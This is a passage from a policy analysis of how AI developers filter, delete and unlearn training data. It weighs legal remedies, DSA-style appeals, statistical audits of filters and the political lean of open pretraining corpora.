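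The complaint must also concern a broken commitment. If a signatory's crawler ignored the robots.txt file on the novelist's site, her server logs could show it. But if the crawler took her chapter from a fan's post on a forum that allowed crawlers, the company may have kept every promise in the code. She might still have a copyright claim, but the complaint channel would not help her much. The channel also does not cover every developer, since in 2025 Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

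### Is there a right to be included?

Neither the GDPR nor copyright law gives anyone a right to have a developer use their text. A few other rules come closer.

The GDPR's accuracy principle requires personal data to be correct and up to date for its purpose. Suppose the local newspaper reports that the group's treasurer is accused of stealing from the pool fund, and months later the group's website reports that a court acquitted him. A developer's filters keep the newspaper's page and drop the group's. The treasurer has a serious complaint, because Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have incomplete data about them completed, and the EDPB wants developers to reduce the risk of incorrect output about people. But the developer could satisfy him by deleting the accusation, and would probably find that easier than adding the acquittal. The right also belongs to the treasurer, not to the group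 that wrote the missing page.

The accuracy principle could sometimes make exclusion more likely. A developer that follows the EDPB's advice to choose official, well-maintained sources has a reason to choose the council's website over the residents' website. The advice concerns personal data, but companies select whole sites at a time, so following it could also exclude a site's other content.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions and, in some cases, lets people contest them and request human intervention. A quality classifier's decisions are fully automated, but the article covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. It would be hard to show that exclusion from a training corpus has a comparable effect.

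Discrimination law looks more promising, because it can apply to rules that seem neutral. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, such a rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A quality threshold could meet this definition, and audits like those of Dodge and colleagues could provide evidence of the disadvantage. But the directive applies only in particular fields, including employment, education, and goods and services offered to the public. A developer that scrapes a page is not offering its author a job or a service, so the directive probably doesn't protect the author.

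Users are in a better position to bring a claim. A chatbot is a service, and people who get worse answers because they belong to an ethnic minority might have a discrimination claim. They would need to show that the service disadvantages them as a group, and the developer could defend its filters as necessary. If they won, the developer might have to make the model work better for them. It could use any suitable text to do this, so no individual author would gain a right to be included in the corpus.

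Article 10 of the AI Act requires representative data for high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models. Once the high-risk rules apply, anyone can report a suspected breach to the national authority, for example if a hiring program's training data contains hardly anyone from their region. The authority could make the provider collect better data, but again nobody would have a right to have a particular document added. For general-purpose models, the Act gives a formal right of complaint only to companies that build products on them.

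### What each remedy changes

Winning a complaint is useful only if the developer can provide a remedy. The table compares the remedies for the woman's page, which a developer used in training, and the pool article, which it left out.

| Remedy | The woman's page | The pool article |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it from the source crawl | Missing from later downloads, but existing copies remain | No help |
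| Delete it from the developer's dataset | Later models do not train on this copy | No help |
| Change the rules for the next model | Similar pages stay out | The article may get in |
| Filter the model's outputs | Still in the model, but users see it less | No help |
| Unlearning | Harder to get out of the model | No help |
| Retrain the model | The new model never trained on it | The article may get in, if the rules changed |
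| Remove or add a separable module | Gone, along with everything else in its module | Could arrive in a new module |

Many developers start from Common Crawl, so it seems a natural first place to request deletion. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove their articles, but the articles were still in its archives, whose content files appeared not to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl had told one publisher that the removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. Its public search tool also returned no results for some of the publishers' sites, even though their articles were still in the archives. Its director, Rich Skrenta, said that the file format does not allow deletion. Common Crawl denied that it had lied to publishers.

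A technical obstacle of this kind does not rule out removal, because an organisation can write a new copy of a file without the unwanted page. But deleting the page would not affect copies that developers had already downloaded. The GDPR requires an organisation that erases data to tell those it passed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but Common Crawl gives its archive to anyone who wants it. Its registry of removal requests may be more useful in practice, since developers can apply it to an old archive if they choose to, much as Apertus did with robots.txt.

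Deleting a page from the developer's own dataset is more reliable, as long as the developer also blocks the page's address, but it does not change models already in use.

Output filters work on those models immediately, but they can be crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to print certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after the chatbot falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Such a filter also hides true statements and affects everyone else with the same name. It is no longer reliable protection once a developer has released the model's parameters, because people who run their own copy can leave it out.

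### How well unlearning works

Unlearning is meant to achieve the effect of retraining with a small fraction of the computation. In a common method, the developer trains the finished model a little further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text, and uses other text to preserve its other abilities.

Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods in *MUSE* (2024), using models with 7 billion parameters that had been trained on news articles or the Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced word-for-word copying and knowledge of the contents to some extent. All but one left strong signs, detectable by membership inference, that the model had trained on the text. The methods often damaged the model's general abilities and worked poorly when requests came one after another, as requests from the public would.

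Other researchers tested whether the information was gone. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they had unlearned, then tested them on the rest, which could not be guessed from the retrained facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker may not need to retrain the model. When they stored the parameters of unlearned models with less precision, a routine way to save memory, the share of "forgotten" knowledge that the models retained rose from 21% to 83% for unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness.

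Methods may have improved since 2024, but in July 2026 the EDPB still described guaranteed deletion as a future possibility. These attacks also require access to the model's parameters, which users of a closed chatbot do not have. A model may have been trained on a page like the woman's only once, so there may be little to unlearn. That makes success hard to check, because a chatbot that never mentions her illness after unlearning might not have mentioned it before either.

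### Retraining and separable modules

Retraining the model without the page is the only complete remedy, provided that no other copy remains in the corpus. It is also far out of proportion to one person's request, because the developer would have to repeat a run over trillions of tokens to leave out a few hundred, and might have to do so again for the next request. Under an EDPB opinion from December 2024, authorities can order the deletion of a whole dataset or model in some cases. They must consider whether deletion is proportionate, so such an order is more likely against a company that built its model on unlawful data throughout than against one that failed to exclude a single page.

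A developer can make data easier to remove by planning for it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, divides a model into modules called experts. One is trained on public data, and each of the others starts from the public model and is trained on one owner's data, which the owner does not have to share. The model sends each piece of text to the experts that suit it. If a newspaper withdraws, the developer can switch off its expert and keep using the rest without further training. The largest version had 37 billion parameters, and adding the owners' experts improved on the public model by an average of 41% across 31 tests.

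This lets a publisher withdraw after training, as long as its articles are not also in the public data. It helps the woman much less, because her page would be one of billions used to train the public expert, which the developer cannot switch off. Giving each person a separate module would not work either, because a module needs far more than one page of text to learn anything useful.

### Why an excluded author has to wait

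Unusually, FlexOlmo could also help people whose text a developer left out. A few thousand residents' groups might pool their pages and train an expert module on local affairs, which a willing developer could add to an existing model. This would create a new version of the model, and the groups would need money and technical help.

For ordinary models, the pool campaigners have even fewer options than the woman. Filters and unlearning methods suppress what a model has learned, but this model never learned from the missing article, so the developer would have to train on it. It could continue training the current model, but that changes the parameters and produces a new model to test and release. Nobody would do this for 800 tokens. The time to correct the rule that dropped the article is when the developer prepares its next corpus.

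In the meantime, a chatbot that searches the web might find the article and use the campaign's arguments in an answer. The model itself would still not have been trained on the article, which would disappear from answers if the group's website closed. A promise to include the article in the next training run can be kept only if the developer saved the text or crawls the site again, and if the page passes every other filter.

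## Could appeals work across billions of decisions?

A developer could invite authors to appeal if their pages were wrongly dropped, and promise to put those pages into its next corpus. The table shows an estimate of how much work this would create, starting from the 97 billion documents that Reflection still had after exact deduplication.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the pool | Reflection's own count | 97 billion |
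| Dropped | 85% of the pool | 82 billion |
| Dropped wrongly | 1% of those | 820 million |
| Appealed | One in 10,000 of the errors | 82,000 |
| Time to review | Ten minutes per appeal | 13,700 hours |

Only the 97 billion is a measurement. Reflection's rules and classifiers removed 82% of tokens in its four main subjects, or 91% counting fuzzy deduplication, and the 85% lies between those figures. The 1% and the appeal rate are guesses. "Wrongly" here means only that a program misapplied the developer's own standard.

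On these assumptions, nine full-time reviewers could do the work in a year, a small expense for a company that trains models on trillions of tokens. If writers whose pages were correctly dropped appealed at the same rate, they would file 8.2 million appeals, which would take reviewers about 1.4 million hours.

The bigger problem is that even if all 82,000 appeals succeeded, the developer would have corrected only 0.01% of its errors. The appeals would also come only from people who know that filters exist, suspect that one dropped their page and care enough to write in. A firm that sells advice on how to appear in chatbots' answers is much more likely to appeal than the residents' group.

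### Why let individuals appeal at all?

Legal scholars developed the case for individual appeals by studying decisions that can deprive someone of an income or a home. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that government agencies were letting software decide matters such as welfare claims without giving people proper notice or a fair hearing. Programmers could also change a policy by mistake when they turned it into code, and the software then applied the mistake to everyone. Citron's remedies included audit trails, so people could find out which rules had led to a decision.

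Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, apply similar reasoning to AI decisions about university places, loans and vaccines. They observe that recent American proposals focus on regulating whole systems in advance, and argue that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions. Using such a right can help other people too because, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out, a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system.

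Not all of this carries over to training data. Unlike a rejected loan applicant, who receives a letter and goes without the money, the residents' group receives no letter, and its article is too short to noticeably change the model. The developer couldn't easily write to everyone, because many pages give no contact details and 82 billion notices would amount to spam. It could let site owners look up their own domains, but only those who already suspected a problem would do so.

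People who want a text removed have a better claim to an individual appeal. The woman with the page about her illness wants it removed whether or not it affects the model, and data-protection law already lets her request this.

For people who want their text included, an appeal is useful mainly because it might expose a common error. If a reviewer finds that a rule about bullet points removed the pool article, the developer learns that the same rule could affect campaign pages across the web. The developer would miss this if the reviewer only restored the article.

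### Why appeals alone would miss the cause

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues against relying on individual appeals to correct social media companies' decisions about which posts to allow. Douek's reason is that important decisions come before moderators review individual posts, when a company designs its rules and software. Regulators tend to imagine something like a court, where moderators apply rules to one post after another and users need a right of appeal. Douek calls this picture misleading and incomplete because it leaves out those earlier decisions.

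Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), which summarises the argument, describes a ban on mask adverts that ended up blocking volunteers who were making masks. Each volunteer could have appealed, but the ban would still have blocked the next one.

The argument is even stronger for a training corpus. Meituan's looser rules let through 21.5 billion more documents. Reviewing a separate appeal for each one, at ten minutes per appeal, would take about 3.6 billion hours, whereas Meituan's team only had to change the rules and run the program again.

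But people who review whole systems find only the problems they look for. Researchers have compared how filters treat different genders, dialects, occupations and regions, but none of the audits compared residents' groups with councils. Reviewers can use complaints to decide where to look, so individual appeals and system-wide review work well together if the developer treats each complaint as evidence about a rule.

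### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The closest existing system comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024. When a platform removes or restricts a user's post, it must send the user a statement of reasons. According to the European Commission, the statement must be clear and specific and must cite the law or term of service behind the decision. The platform also files an anonymised copy in a public database. The user can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body, or go to court.

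The first row of the next table comes from the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* and covers the six months to early September 2026. The other rows come from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up figures from the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025.

| Stage | Number | Share the platform lost |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of reasons | 3.8 billion | – |
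| Internal complaints decided | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Out-of-court disputes decided | 7,770 | 85.5% |

These figures show that companies can give reasons for billions of decisions, 43% of which were fully automated. Many of these decisions are simple because product removals by a few marketplaces dominate the total, as Maynard notes in *DSA Transparency Database*. One corpus on Reflection's scale would need about 22 times as many statements of reasons.

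Companies can also handle millions of appeals. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in half a year, nearly twice the 8.2 million in the heavier version of the corpus calculation. Platforms received roughly one complaint for every 84 statements, although the two counts cover different periods and some complaints are about posts that a platform left up. The corpus calculation assumes a far lower appeal rate, which is reasonable because nobody tells authors when a filter drops their pages.

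Since the law began to apply, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People tend to appeal when they think a decision is wrong, so this is not the platforms' general error rate. In Maynard's figures, the rate ranges from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

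The 85.5% in the last row needs even more careful interpretation. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the independent bodies, which made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72% of them, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Default rulings probably explain much of Maynard's higher figure.

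Winning an appeal doesn't always help, because the independent bodies' decisions are not binding. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok ended up treating content as one body, User Rights, had recommended in close to 90% of cases, while Meta did so in about 13%. Some of the writers work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that such bodies are useful, but the low figure for Meta runs against that interest.

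The public database is also less useful than its size suggests. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million statements from eight platforms with the platforms' own summary reports. Facebook's two totals roughly agreed for content it had removed or restricted on its own initiative under its own terms. YouTube reported 30 million such actions against user content, but the database contained only 170,000. Outsiders also cannot match the statements to particular posts, so they cannot check whether a decision was right. The per-document log described earlier would avoid this problem because it identifies each page.

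Even reaching the right form can be difficult. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has promised to put its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. In November 2026, an outside study described on the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* page found that the dispute system was working, but that its effectiveness depended on clearer law and better cooperation from both sides.

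Appeals are harder for a training corpus than for a platform. A platform knows which account posted something, so it can notify the user, and it can restore a removed post the same day. A web page left out of a corpus may have no identifiable author to notify, and it can't be included until the next corpus is built.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). OpenAI must meet the DSA's stricter rules for such services by January 2027. But the DSA's system of reasons and appeals is for people whose content a platform restricts, and it does not appear to cover pages that OpenAI leaves out of its training data.

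### Appeals against rules

An appeal against a rule would suit training data better than appeals against individual decisions. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. Such a right makes sense when many people each suffer a very small loss that adds up to a large one.

Suppose a developer publishes a rule that removes pages made up mostly of bullet points. It explains that the rule is meant to remove menus and lists of links, and gives the share of pages removed. Forty residents' groups then complain that the rule also removes their objections to planning decisions. They send examples and explain what the pages have in common, without needing to prove what happened to any one page.

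A reviewer draws a new random sample, because the groups will have chosen pages that help their case. The sample includes pages from similar groups and, for comparison, pages on the same subjects from council websites. The developer runs its filters over both sets. The reviewer compares how many pages from each set pass, then asks people to read some of the rejected pages and judge them by the developer's written standard.

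If the complaint is right, the developer corrects the rule, perhaps by exempting bullet points that are full sentences. If a quality classifier is at fault, the developer can revise the judge's prompt, add campaign pages to the labelled examples and retrain the classifier. It then runs the new version over the dropped pages it has kept, or over the next crawl.

Rerunning a rule about bullet points takes very little compute. Rerunning a classifier takes more, about 310,000 GPU-hours for 82 billion pages at the speed of Essential AI's model, so a developer would save up several corrections and make them in one run.

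Correcting a rule could fix many more errors than individual appeals. If one rule caused 1% of the 820 million errors, correcting it would fix 8.2 million, 100 times as many as if all 82,000 individual appeals succeeded.

However, a correction that restores some pages may remove others. Reflection kept only its top nine quality tiers, so if a correction moved campaign pages up into the ninth, other pages would drop into the tenth, and their authors would have had no part in the appeal. The developer should therefore test each correction on a fixed random sample of the whole pool and publish what the correction removes as well as what it restores.

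### How many pages does a test need?

Suppose the filters keep 13% of the pages from councils and 10% of those from residents' groups. The gap looks small, but it means that the residents' groups have almost a quarter fewer pages in the corpus than they would have at the councils' rate. To detect such a gap reliably, the reviewer needs about this many pages from each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

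Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two retention rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would show a difference one time in 20 if the filters treated the groups alike. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a true gap of *p*₁ − *p*₂ four times in five. With rates of 0.13 and 0.10, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 pages per group. On average, the filters would keep 230 of the council pages and 177 of the residents' pages.

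| Retention rates | Pages needed per group |
|---|---|
| 13% and 6.5% | 320 |
| 13% and 10% | 1,770 |
| 13% and 12% | 17,200 |

Smaller gaps need far larger samples, but the size of the corpus makes no practical difference. The same 1,770 pages per group would be enough for a corpus of a billion documents or a hundred billion. Comparing retention rates doesn't require reading the pages, but someone has to establish what kind of site each page came from.

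A gap in retention does not prove that the filters made mistakes, so people also have to read dropped pages, which China's sampling rule does not require. Suppose 1% of the dropped council pages and 2% of the dropped residents' pages were dropped by mistake. To tell these rates apart, reviewers would have to read about 2,300 dropped pages from each group. At ten minutes a page, both samples would take about 770 hours, less than 6% of the time needed for the individual appeals.

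The formula assumes that each page is independent evidence, but pages from one website tend to pass or fail together because they often share a layout and an author. If the reviewer took ten pages from each site and the correlation between results from the same site was 0.2, the sample would have to be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, or nearly 5,000 pages per group. Taking one page from each of 1,770 sites avoids the problem.

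Repeated testing can also mislead. If 100 groups each test a filter that treats everyone alike, about five will find a significant difference by chance. The reviewer could use a significance level of 0.05% instead of 5%, which raises the number of pages required from 1,770 to about 4,200. Or it could repeat every positive test on a new sample before asking the developer to change anything.

### Spammers, secrets and small developers

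Published rules are easier to evade, and spammers and propagandists have reason to try. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text planted to influence models can pass curation filters.

This is a good reason for developers to keep their methods of detecting spam and manipulation private. It is a weaker reason to hide ordinary rules about length, format or language, many of which are already public. For quality classifiers, a developer could publish the written standard and the removal rates, and give the exact threshold and the classifier only to the reviewer. Some risk remains, because spammers can learn what to imitate even from a general description. But secrecy also prevents honest authors from pointing out mistakes.

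Developers may also object that their filters are trade secrets. In Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), a lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society describes how the same argument kept criminal defendants from getting information they could have used to question computer-derived evidence. The author of a dropped web page has much less at stake, so the case for forcing a company to publish its classifier is weaker.

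A reviewer can decide an appeal against a rule without publishing the filters, though, by testing them in confidence and releasing only the totals. This kind of access is possible, since the writers' experts inspected Anthropic's data and source code in a secure environment during the *Bartz* lawsuit. The reviewer should not give page-by-page results to anyone who asks, because a rival could submit millions of pages and use the results to train a copy of the classifier.

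The cost would fall most heavily on small developers, since a test needs the same number of pages however small the corpus is. The DSA exempts most micro and small enterprises (European Commission, *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces*, 2026), and a similar exemption would make sense here. It should take into account how widely other developers use a corpus, because a small team can publish one that many adopt. A company that trains on someone else's filtered corpus should be able to pass complaints to the publisher, whose correction would reach everyone who downloads the next version.

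### Organised complainants

Appeals Centre Europe had its busiest month in March 2026, with more than 3,000 disputes, and credits "strong engagement from user groups". Such groups can legitimately help people who would not complain alone, but they also make the number of complaints depend on how well people are organised as well as on how badly a platform treats them. If a developer let in more text from whoever complained most, companies and political campaigns could gradually reshape the corpus.

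Random sampling offers some protection against repeated complaints. Complaints would determine which rules the reviewer tests, but the sample would determine the result, so sending the same complaint a thousand times would carry no more weight than sending it once. Organised groups could still take up all the reviewer's time, so the reviewer should reserve part of its budget for groups that have not complained, for example by picking languages and regions at random.

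Charging a fee is another way to discourage weak complaints. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that influenced the DSA. In the experiment, platforms made more accurate decisions when users could take disputes to an outside body whose rulings were binding. Users had to pay a significant fee, which the platform reimbursed if they won.

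The final law made the user's fee small and optional, and competition then removed it. Users can choose among eleven bodies, which puts any that charge at a disadvantage. Hungary's body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. Platforms now pay whether they win or lose, which Sullivan and colleagues argue rewards quantity over quality. Their article draws on a working group of online platforms, which have an interest in paying for fewer cases, but the incentive they describe is real.

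For appeals against rules, a fee would deter the residents' group sooner than a marketing firm. Requiring a reasonable number of examples from different websites would be fairer, because an honest group can collect them for free. Some limit on repeated complaints is also necessary. Platforms can suspend users who keep filing baseless ones, and Maynard counts about 1.5 million such suspensions at YouTube in half a year. Since YouTube decides which complaints about its decisions are baseless, that figure could reflect users abusing the system, YouTube being too strict, or both.

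### Who should judge?

The developer has the data and can act fastest, and the DSA figures suggest that platforms correct many of their own decisions when users complain. But reversing a decision about one post takes a platform little effort. A developer has more reason to reject a complaint about a rule, because admitting the rule is wrong could mean retraining a classifier and rebuilding a corpus.

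An outside reviewer would be more independent, but should not have the final say on everything. EU lawmakers made the DSA bodies' decisions non-binding partly because they feared handing the work of courts to private organisations. A technical reviewer can reasonably settle the factual question of whether a classifier follows its written standard. Whether a different rule would produce an equally good model is also a factual question, but the developer has to run the experiments and the reviewer can only check them. Whether the standard itself is fair depends on values, and statisticians and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

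In the EU, the AI Office is well suited to organise the factual reviews, since it can already ask for a developer's confidential documentation. Lawmakers would have to give it the power to hear these appeals. It should assign each case to a reviewer itself and pay reviewers a fixed budget, so that they do not compete for complainants or earn more by taking weak cases.

Developers would also need a reason to cooperate. A reviewer could rule against any developer that fails to provide its filters or scores, but default rulings under the DSA have frustrated many users because platforms do not have to act on them. A default ruling would have more force if it barred the developer from using the disputed rule in its next corpus until the developer allowed the test.

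## Can a fair procedure replace a politically balanced corpus?

Even if a classifier follows its written standard perfectly, people will argue about whether the standard is fair, especially if the corpus seems to lean politically. Some critics use an outcome standard and judge the corpus by its contents, such as the share of text that supports each viewpoint. Others use a procedural standard and look at how the developer made the corpus. They want public rules that apply equally to every page, reasons for decisions, and a way to appeal them.

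The case for judging outcomes is that a model learns from the text in its corpus, however the developer chose it. If nearly all the text about immigration takes one side, the model will be better at stating that side's arguments, and published thresholds won't help the people who use it. Judging outcomes can also expose unintended or hidden bias. For example, a developer that wanted to exclude a movement could pick a neutral-looking rule that removes most of the movement's pages.

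The case for judging a corpus by the procedure used to build it is that people who disagree about politics can still agree on rules, as rival parties do when they accept the same election law. Nobody then has to decide how much text each viewpoint deserves, a power many people would not want a company or government to have.

### Balanced compared with what?

Anyone who wants a balanced corpus needs a baseline to compare it with, and each of the obvious ones has a problem.

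| Baseline | What the corpus would contain | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | As much left-leaning text as right-leaning text | Many disputes have more than two sides, some of them tiny |
| Public support | Shares that match votes or opinion polls | Results depend on the country and the year |
| The web | The same shares as the crawl | Movements that publish most get the most space |
| Expert opinion | More text for better-supported views | Someone has to choose the experts, and many disputes are about values |

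Aiming for the centre does not avoid the problem. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that moderate views are also a political position, and that taking no position tends to favour whichever side is stronger. They still think developers should try to get closer to neutrality, which can be a matter of degree.

Deciding which pages are political is also hard. The residents' article about the swimming pool defends a public service, so one reader might call it left-leaning. Another might see a complaint about a wasteful council, or no politics.

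### What open corpora contain

The most detailed measurements come from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They drew random samples from the training data of three open model families, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them settled disagreements. "Neutral" included both centrist and non-political text.

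| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of main training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, main training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, main training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
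| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

All six datasets lean left, although about 95% of the documents in the main training corpora are neutral. On a test set of American news articles, the labelling models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true lean may be larger. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also showed a left lean in the three corpora where the researchers tried it.

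A developer could easily give left-leaning and right-leaning documents equal shares of Dolma 3 by dropping 44% of the left-leaning ones, or by using the right-leaning ones 1.77 times as often, which is a smaller adjustment than Reflection made for code. Justifying equal shares as the goal would be harder.

Ceron and colleagues also tested whether models take the same positions as their training data. On eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, they compared the documents for and against each policy with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting advice tools. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, in many wordings. The average correlation between data and answers was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

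That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, and the one for Pythia was not statistically significant. The four main corpora are also so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. The researchers warn that they have not shown that changing the data would change the model.

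It is also unclear whether filters caused the lean, because the samples contain only text that developers kept. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which the researchers call the least curated corpora, lean further left than the two used for OLMo 3. This suggests that heavy filtering is not the main cause, but the corpora also have different sources. To find out, someone would have to label the pages that developers dropped as well.

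Ceron and colleagues also cite research on narrower topics. Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar correlation for documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases, and Waight and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese state media in an open dataset. Despite their findings, Ceron and colleagues argue that developers should document what their corpora contain and explain their choices, rather than balance the content. Giving every opinion equal space, they argue, could mean including texts that defend Nazism.

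### Is curation more like a bet or a trial?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished kinds of procedural justice by whether there is a standard for judging the result apart from the procedure. In pure procedural justice, there is no such standard, so any result of a fair procedure is fair. If friends place fair bets and nobody cheats, the money each ends up with is fairly theirs, even if one of them has won it all. In imperfect procedural justice, people know what the right result would be, but no procedure is certain to reach it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, yet a court that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person.

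When the aim is useful text, curation resembles a trial. The developer can test whether the filter selected useful text by training models on the result.

Political content looks more like the bets, since nobody can name the correct shares. But the gamblers agreed to play and the dice were fair, whereas authors never agreed to the filter, and a quality classifier is designed to favour text that resembles its examples. A lottery among all web pages would be closer to pure procedural justice, but it would let in spam, and the crawler's quotas would still favour well-linked sites.

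Some shares are unacceptable even though no single share is correct. Almost anyone would object to a corpus that contained nothing from a party with a third of the vote, even if the developer had followed its rules scrupulously. Political content therefore also has an outcome standard, but a vague one that rules out extremes. This makes curation an imperfect procedure in both respects. Good rules make a fair corpus more likely, but people still have to check the result.

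### One filter and two movements

Suppose a developer trains a quality classifier to prefer text that reads like an encyclopaedia. The developer publishes the rule, uses the same threshold for every page and hears appeals. The Yellows, a political movement, appeal because the classifier keeps 10% of their pages but 20% of those from another movement, the Blues.

A log of every document would show whether the classifier caused the gap, rather than the blocklist or deduplication, and whether both movements faced the same version and threshold. A reviewer could then sort the pages by type and might find this:

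| Type of page | Blue pages | Kept | Yellow pages | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reports | 60,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Personal posts | 40,000 | 2,000 | 80,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The classifier keeps 30% of the reports and 5% of the posts from each movement, so the whole gap arises because the Blues write more reports.

If the classifier had instead kept fewer of the Yellows' reports than of the Blues', the reviewer could have swapped the names and slogans in a sample of reports and rescored them. A change in the scores would show that the classifier was responding to politics as well as style. That would violate its written standard, so the Yellows should win.

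According to the figures in the table, the classifier has done what the developer said it would do, so the dispute is now about the standard. The Yellows say that the Blues can afford researchers, while Yellow members write about their own lives. The developer says that a model learns more facts from reports than from posts. Both could be right. An experiment could measure how many facts the model would lose if the developer kept more posts, but not whether the loss would be worth it.

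The appeal also could not establish what share of the corpus each movement should have. Suppose the crawler had found a million Yellow pages and still only 100,000 Blue ones. At the same rates, the filter would keep 100,000 Yellow pages and 20,000 Blue ones. The Yellows could still complain that the filter keeps their pages half as often as Blue pages, and the Blues could now complain that they have only one page in six. If the developer raised the Yellows' rate to 20%, the Blues would have only one page in eleven.

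Rawls also wrote about neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and according to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he argued that nobody can achieve all three together. This developer's procedure is neutral because it applies the same test to every page, but its effect is not neutral. The developer's aim may be neutral too, though Fisher and colleagues point out that outsiders can never be sure of a decision-maker's intentions.

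### How archivists choose

Archivists cannot keep everything, so they have long had to decide which documents are worth preserving, a task they call appraisal. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers also practise appraisal when they filter a corpus, and that appraisal always involves value judgements. For example, the audits described earlier suggest that measuring quality by resemblance to Wikipedia means choosing whose writing to value.

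The paper compares how the makers of four corpora treated offensive text. OpenAI used a blocklist for WebText, the corpus behind GPT-2. The volunteers who built the Pile mostly documented offensive text and left it in, but deliberately excluded some sources. The makers of ROOTS, a project with more than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries, removed documents with a high proportion of flagged words, using a different list for each language. The Allen Institute for AI built separate filters for the different sources in Dolma, an earlier version of the corpus that Ceron and colleagues sampled. These differences suggest that offensiveness is not simply a technical property of text.

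A more openly political example is DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team wrote in its technical report that it had removed contentious content, such as values influenced by regional cultures, to keep the model from showing unnecessary bias on controversial topics. It blamed this filtering for the model's weaker results on a set of moral questions associated with American values. But someone had to decide which values were regional, and removing a controversy doesn't make a model neutral if, as Fisher and colleagues argue, silence favours the stronger side.

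Archivists do not try to make their collections politically balanced. Desai and colleagues describe several other things they do:

- They record where material came from, and why they kept or rejected it.
- They consult people whom the material affects, and sometimes annotate offensive documents instead of removing them.
- They write finding aids, which are guides to what a collection holds.
- They support community archives, where the people concerned help set the criteria for selection.

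The records and finding aids transfer most easily, since search tools for open corpora already provide some of the same functions. Annotation is harder. A historian reads the note next to the document, but a model would learn from the note only if the developer put it into the training text. Community selection is slow, and Desai and colleagues warn that it can burden the groups with the least time and money. They suggest that communities could help choose the criteria, which a program would then apply to the whole corpus. In the example above, some Yellows might help label the pages the classifier learns from.

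Community archives are partly a response to what earlier collecting had produced. Historians who wanted to write about ordinary people found little about them in the official collections, and archivists changed how they collected.

### What the US government asks for

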